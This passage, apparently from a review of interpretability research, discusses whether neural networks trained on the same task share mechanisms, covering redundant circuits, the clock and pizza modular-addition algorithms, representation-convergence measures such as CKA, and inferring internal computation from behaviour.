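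Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms, each able to support the task. But when they removed either subnetwork from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to chance for a choice between two names, even though more than 90% of the other subnetwork remained. Either the 96 connections that the subnetworks share are essential, or the rest of the model interferes once one subnetwork is gone. So in the intact model, neither subnetwork is an independent backup for the other.

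*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that structurally different circuits can be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, and that the search samples these versions more or less by chance. If so, counting circuits overstates the number of mechanisms.

### The clock and the pizza

Addition on a clock face is a good test case because one can check every input. The numbers from 0 to 58 form only 3,481 pairs, and all networks that add every pair correctly give the same answers.

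Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, claimed that small transformers learn this task in at least two ways. In both, the network places the numbers around a circle, so that $a$ sits at the angle $wa$. The "clock" adds the two angles. The "pizza" averages the two points and uses the direction of their midpoint. The two methods predict different scores for a candidate answer $c$:

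$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{pizza: }\big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. It is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other, so the pizza method gives a weak answer for those pairs. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings $w$.

Zhong and colleagues examined one network with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in the correct answer's score was unrelated to $a-b$. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention, which they took to be a clock.

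Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. They studied hundreds of trained networks in which each first-layer unit responds roughly as $\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi')$. If the phases $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are equal, the layer contains only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the pizza. The phases were nearly always equal, with either kind of attention. They also examined two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each supposed type, and found the same flat disc of activity in both. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both types as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

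This is strong evidence against a clock in the first layer, but the gap between 0.17 and 0.85 in the outputs remains. Whether the two networks use one algorithm or two depends on how detailed a description of the algorithm has to be.

### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their hidden representations grow more alike and approach a shared statistical picture of the world, even between text models and image models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but adds that researchers do not agree on what the representations converge to.

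Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that common similarity scores rise with model size even when two representations are unrelated. One such score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares similarity tables on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated, normally distributed activity in $d$ units on $n$ inputs, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 units and 0.5 for 1,000 units. Depth also raises scores, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

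The remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, which removes any real correspondence, and measure the remaining score. After this correction, most of the convergence in CKA and similar global measures disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in the distances between them. For unrelated representations, the expected overlap between an input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 inputs is 1%, regardless of width.

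Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had more similar representations overall than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 against 0.612).

None of these scores shows whether two models compute in the same way, because models can treat the same images as similar through different steps. Evidence from interventions is more relevant. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small transformers to predict a random sequence with four states. In each 64-dimensional hidden layer, three dimensions were necessary and sufficient for the task. These three-dimensional cores pointed in unrelated directions, but their activities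 had a correlation of about 0.99 after a linear change of coordinates.

Any networks that encode only the current state would match almost perfectly, because a linear change of coordinates can always map four centred points that span three dimensions onto four others. The best prediction depends only on the current state, which makes the match less surprising.

Schiffman found that in each of six language models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, a single direction controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Reversing the activity along that direction reversed the model's preference. This is good evidence that the models share a variable, though they may compute it differently. In three training runs on addition modulo 53, the transformers all learned to use rotations, but the frequencies differed between runs.

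### Why diversity is not symmetry breaking

None of these studies measures an overlap distribution. Huang, Singh and colleagues averaged their distances over the 1,225 pairs in each group of 50 networks. An average of 0.5 could mean that every pair is at distance 0.5, or that half the pairs are at 0.2 and half at 0.8. Only the second pattern would resemble one-step replica symmetry breaking.

Even a full histogram would not show whether replica symmetry is broken, because training does not sample solutions at random. Random samples can also be diverse without replica symmetry breaking, as in the parity machine at low load. If every training run gave similar results, the symmetry could still be broken, because the algorithm might keep returning to one small part of the solution space.

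### Inferring the workings from behaviour

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained several decision-making networks to imitate the same expert. A formal check confirmed that the networks produced identical probabilities of moving from one situation to the next, but their internal representations differed.

When networks with different internal computations behave identically, their behaviour supports only conclusions that hold for all of them. In an extreme example constructed by He and colleagues, a recurrent network and a chain without feedback have exactly the same output probabilities at a fixed delay after the input, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

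Further assumptions can narrow the range of internal computations that could produce the same behaviour. In some cases, for example, a student network can match its teacher's function only by copying the teacher's hidden units. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, requiring robustness to noise in the weights determines how similar the hidden representations of different inputs are. An observer who sees only the outputs would have to know that such a condition holds to infer the internal computation from it.

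If networks agree only on the training data, more testing helps, but networks with similar internals on familiar inputs may still behave differently on other inputs. With stronger feature learning, the recurrent networks had more similar dynamics on the trained task, but their errors varied more on longer trials.

A test is most useful when the candidate mechanisms predict different results. Clock and pizza networks that add perfectly give the same sums for all 3,481 pairs, so the sums alone cannot distinguish them. The score behind each answer can help if it is available, because a pizza network's answers should have the lowest confidence when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on its circles, while a clock network's answers should not show this pattern.
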